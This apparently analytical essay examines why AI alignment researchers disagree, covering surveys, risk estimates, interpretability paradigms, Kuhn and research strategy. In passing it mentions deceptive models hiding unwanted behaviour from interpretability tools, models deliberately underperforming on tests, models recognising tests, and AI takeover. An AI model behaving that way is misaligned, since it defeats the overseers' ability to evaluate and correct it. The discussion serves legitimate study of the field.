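Seven people rated feature and circuit analysis, the attempt to explain networks part by part, and their ratings varied more than numbers picked at random from 1 to 5, which would have a variance of about 2. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, for example, would have the same average and variance as the actual ratings. Seven is too few to show that the whole field is divided into enthusiasts and doubters, but these ratings are nothing like a consensus. Most of the people who rated the validation and application of interpretability methods, however, thought it important.

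Respondents agreed most about ways of detecting dangerous abilities or behaviour, and least about ways of preventing harm or explaining how models work. Some of the agreement arises because ratings near the top of a scale have little room to differ. People may also have favoured their own specialties, which O'Brien and colleagues could not check because the survey was anonymous, but that bias should have raised the ratings for circuit analysis too. Almost all the respondents (52 of 53) gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. This is a sign of optimism more than of agreement, because they rated different areas.

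Support for interpretability may have fallen. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 people in the field, who were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, behavioural evaluations and governance research. In the later survey, evaluations still had broad support but circuit analysis did not. The two groups were small and answered different questions, and the interviewer warned readers not to give the interview results much weight.

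### Risk and progress

Estimates of risk vary widely, even among people whose job is to reduce it. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the views of 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers asked for the probability that humans will go extinct or permanently lose control of their future before 2100. The median answer was 25%, but answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

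Some of this spread comes from the wording. One respondent did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, while another asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. Different expectations about timing explain only about 6% of the variation. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do most jobs sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

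The respondents agreed more about where to put additional effort. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average they leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, although those who expected very capable AI by 2032 leaned towards more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas most in need of significantly more resources, but the others may have thought it important and already well enough funded. In papers they wrote for the meeting, attendees disagreed about how well alignment was going. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour seen in recent models, while others thought current models were still misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic in more capable ones.

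A broader sample would probably have disagreed more. One commenter guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. Another listed groups that the meeting might have underrepresented, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An organiser replied that the leaders who attended held a wide range of views.

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they cannot control. On a scale of agreement from 1 to 5, the claim that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI averaged 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among respondents in industry. But only 9.3% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship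 programme.

People who think the risks are overstated seldom become safety researchers, so much of the agreement inside the field probably existed before its members joined. By Aviezer Tucker's standard, that agreement is weaker evidence for outsiders, because a shared outlook explains it as well as shared knowledge does. Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain some of the scepticism outside the field. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Scepticism may instead have kept them from reading the arguments.

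Another set of polls shows how much the choice of respondents matters. CaML, an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, questioned a panel of 14 researchers and then opened its polls to readers of an online forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports average answers on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). The forum averaged −1.2 and the panel +1.2 on the statement that work on preventing AI from causing suffering on a vast scale is now more important than work on preventing human extinction and similar disasters. A commenter pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists worked mainly on animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI.

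The panel's answers to this question had a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as if its members had answered at random. The panel was also divided over whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. Its average answer was +0.4, although 84% of forum voters thought such systems will be able to do this. Some panellists said it would depend on how the developers trained the system.

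### What joint documents record

Researchers have also tried to state their agreement in joint documents. The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities for AI safety, and the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence about what AI can do, its risks and ways of reducing them. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither the first edition of the Singapore Consensus nor the 2025 report explicitly ranks research directions. Researchers can therefore endorse the same list while disagreeing about which items matter. In *Expert Survey*, average importance ranged from 2 to 5 across research areas, many of which came from a similar overview.

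These documents mostly record agreement about problems, and some agreement about which methods are worth studying. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, give a long list of unsolved problems in interpretability. Agreement on results would mean agreeing that a certain kind of training reliably prevents a certain kind of misbehaviour, as doctors agree that smoking causes cancer.

Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* draws the same distinction for agent foundations, a mathematical branch of the field that tries to define things like goals and agency. Researchers there have no agreed concepts, theories or methods, but they generally agree on a group of problems that a future theory should solve.

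Researchers only partly agree even on what the problem is, because people use "alignment" for aims that can conflict. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three aims. Some researchers want a system to reliably do what its users and developers ask. Others want to prevent AI from creating or worsening harmful social trends, such as discrimination, even when it works as its developers intended. A third group wants to prevent future systems from pursuing goals of their own and escaping human control.

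Alignment researchers can agree about everything an experiment found and still disagree about whether it was progress. Suppose developers find a way to stop a language model from making up facts. Researchers who want reliable answers or worry about misinformation will welcome this, but one who fears an AI takeover may object that it makes the model more competent without making its goals any safer.

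### Whether the field is "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic, and some hope it will soon acquire a paradigm. They argue that without shared concepts and standards, every proposal seems equally worth investigating, and newcomers have to learn who wrote a paper before they can tell how it fits into the field. In complexity theory, by contrast, a trained reader can usually see what kind of result a paper contains and why it matters without knowing its author.

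Others think it would be a mistake to settle on one paradigm early. Researchers might build it around a basic idea such as agency, but a full theory of agency could take decades, and AI companies will not wait for it. If researchers instead agree on assumptions about what future AI will be like and what counts as good behaviour, they could make steady progress on the wrong problem. Alignment may also be closer to engineering, where people keep several approaches because different problems need different solutions.

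People sometimes mean different things by the label. *Conversation about paradigms* remarks that most people who use it do not seem to have read Kuhn, and favours a field that can create a paradigm, find its faults and replace it. Kuhn recognised in 1969 that rival schools have paradigms of their own, so the useful question is whether any of those paradigms supplies puzzles that researchers can solve.

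A closer reading of Kuhn also suggests what to do about the disagreement. He thought that paradigms win by solving a few problems that researchers already regard as acute. If he was right, alignment researchers would do better to find out which problems their rivals consider important and solve one of them by their own methods. Franklin won followers in much this way by explaining the Leyden jar. Explaining their assumptions to each other until they compromise would not give alignment researchers a paradigm.

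Detecting hidden capabilities, which includes catching models that deliberately do badly on tests, is a plausible candidate for such a problem. Sixteen people rated it in *Expert Survey*, more than rated any other area. The average and variance of their tractability ratings imply that twelve gave it a 4 and four gave it a 5.

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that one part of the field, interpretability, already has a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and earlier work on neural networks. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron, much as neuroscientists look for the images that most excite a brain cell. They also switch off parts of a network to find out what those parts do, as neuroscientists do by cooling or destroying brain tissue.

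Sharkey describes two waves of research within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012, researchers showed that networks contain parts that people can understand, but they could not explain neurons that respond to unrelated things. The second wave began in 2022 with sparse autoencoders, and by 2025 this approach also had serious problems. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a "feature", the basic unit that an autoencoder is supposed to find. Features that had seemed basic split into smaller ones when researchers used a larger autoencoder, and tests on practical tasks gave mixed results.

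Sharkey proposes a possible third wave that divides up a network's parameters (the numbers fixed by training) instead of its activity. The pieces must add up to the original network, and each should do one simple job. If one piece stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the network's answers on other subjects. In 2025 the method did not work well enough on large models for researchers to show that it solved the earlier problems.

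*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues the opposite with a thought experiment about computer chips. Engineers understand chips completely, but someone who studied one by disabling parts of it would not discover how it works. In a second thought experiment, researchers find a signal that rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, and they conclude that it represents two unrelated things. Anyone who knows about entropy, a measure of disorder that increases in both cases, would see that the signal may represent only one.

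The disagreement is smaller than the papers' titles suggest. Sharkey concedes that computational neuroscience has not made much progress, and that interpretability may well count as pre-paradigmatic if it is regarded as a branch of machine learning. Interpretability researchers share concepts and methods, but they still disagree about whether these are good enough to solve the field's main puzzles.

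### Four explanations for the disagreement

Low agreement in alignment has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| The field is young | Researchers agree more about older topics than newer ones, and agreement rises over the years |
| The subject keeps changing | Researchers settle questions about one generation of models, then have to reopen them for the next |
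| Nobody can test systems that do not exist yet | Researchers agree about present models but not about future ones, even after long discussion |
| The main approaches do not work | Problems accumulate, leading researchers give up their methods, and agreement rises only after a change of approach |

The field's youth does not explain well why alignment researchers agree more on some topics than on others. People have monitored AI agents based on language models for only a few years, yet researchers largely agree that this work is important. Sharkey dates interpretability to about 2012, and its central methods are among the most disputed. But these ratings measure opinions about what to fund, and it is easier to agree that agents need monitoring than to agree on how a network works. A better test would be to ask alignment researchers the same questions every few years. Without such surveys,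 youth remains a possible explanation for the disagreement, particularly since most of the field's work is recent.

The speed of change in AI explains some disagreements. For example, a new model may recognise tests that its predecessor did not, so researchers have to establish again what each test measures. O'Brien and colleagues noted in May 2025 that models trained to reason at length had raised new safety problems since their survey closed in March. But some disputes have outlasted many generations of models. Researchers noticed by 2016 that artificial neurons can respond to unrelated things, and ten years later they were still arguing about why, so that dispute did not come from new models reopening a settled question.

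Researchers' risk estimates vary widely, and the best explanation is that no one can test future systems. Other sciences settle many disputes by experiment, but no experiment on today's models can directly show whether a method will control a much more capable one. Researchers therefore have to judge how far present results will apply to future systems, and more evidence can increase their disagreement.

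Suppose two researchers each think a training method has a 50% chance of working on a far more capable system. One believes that success on a present model is three times as likely if the method will work later as it is if the method will fail. The other believes that success now is equally likely either way. After one successful experiment, the first researcher's confidence rises to 75%, and after three independent successes it reaches 96%. The second researcher's confidence stays at 50%. Both have seen the same evidence and reasoned correctly from their own assumptions, but they now disagree widely about whether the method will work.

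Discussion has not removed this kind of disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed podcast arguments about AI risk between leading proponents and critics of AI, and found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts, not morals. It also describes an earlier project in which small groups of experts with opposing views worked together for months and converged very little. The podcast's guests are not a sample of alignment researchers, but the result is consistent with the spread of estimates among the safety leaders.

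Lack of access to future systems cannot explain disputes about present ones, though. Interpretability researchers can experiment freely on existing networks, and they still disagree about what a feature is.

The failure of existing approaches explains these disputes better. Supporters of sparse autoencoders ran into one problem after another, and two leading teams gave up on explaining whole networks. AE Studio's earlier *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve the problem or covered the plausible approaches well. Some are more pessimistic. In a comment on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), Michael Dickens, a member of CaML's panel, did not expect any current approach to work and thought the eventual solution would be completely different.

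If failed methods fully explained the disagreement, agreement should rise once researchers adopt better ones. It is too early to look for this in interpretability, where researchers dissatisfied with the same tool have gone in different directions. Nick Cammarata returned to individual neurons, Sharkey turned to parameters, and others chose to work directly on practical safety tasks. Not every approach has failed, since Anthropic uses some newer interpretability tools to monitor its models. A researcher who says a field is not on track may still think it is making real progress, but too slowly to finish before much more capable systems arrive.

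### Whether alignment researchers should agree sooner

Early agreement could do harm if researchers abandon a good method after a few disappointing results, as they do in Zollman's model. Funders can add to this danger. O'Brien and colleagues warned that, without better guidance, money and attention may go to the most visible laboratories and prevailing approaches and crowd out work that would do more good.

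Alignment researchers may not have time to wait for agreement. The median safety leader in the 2026 survey gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do over 90% of present-day jobs by 2033. Researchers in optics took far longer than that to unite around a theory. Disagreement also makes decisions harder now, because a company that wants to know whether a model is safe to release will get different answers from different researchers.

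Whether to split researchers among several approaches or concentrate them on one depends on how likely a small group is to succeed and how much adding everyone else would raise its chances. Suppose researchers are split equally among five approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 67%, so putting everyone on a single approach would be better only if it raised that approach's chance above 67%. Now suppose the deadline is so close that each group has only a 5% chance of finishing. The chance that at least one succeeds falls to 23%, and concentrating would be better if it gave a single approach a 40% chance.

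A deadline therefore favours concentration only if small groups cannot finish in time and researchers have good reason to think they have picked the right approach. If they pick wrongly, a close deadline also leaves them less time to find out. Spreading researchers across the five approaches is less useful than calculated if all five share a flaw, such as relying on tests that a model can recognise.

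Researchers could reduce the harm from disagreement by agreeing on tests while continuing to pursue rival methods. Jha and colleagues recommend separate conferences and pools of reviewers for people with different aims. Reviewers could then judge work by standards they accept, and agreement within each group would probably rise, but researchers would find it harder to persuade people outside their own group. Teams that share an aim can compare their rival methods more directly by trying them on the same models, in which somebody else has planted a hidden fault, and measuring how often each method finds it. They would still have to argue about whether planted faults resemble the ones that arise naturally.
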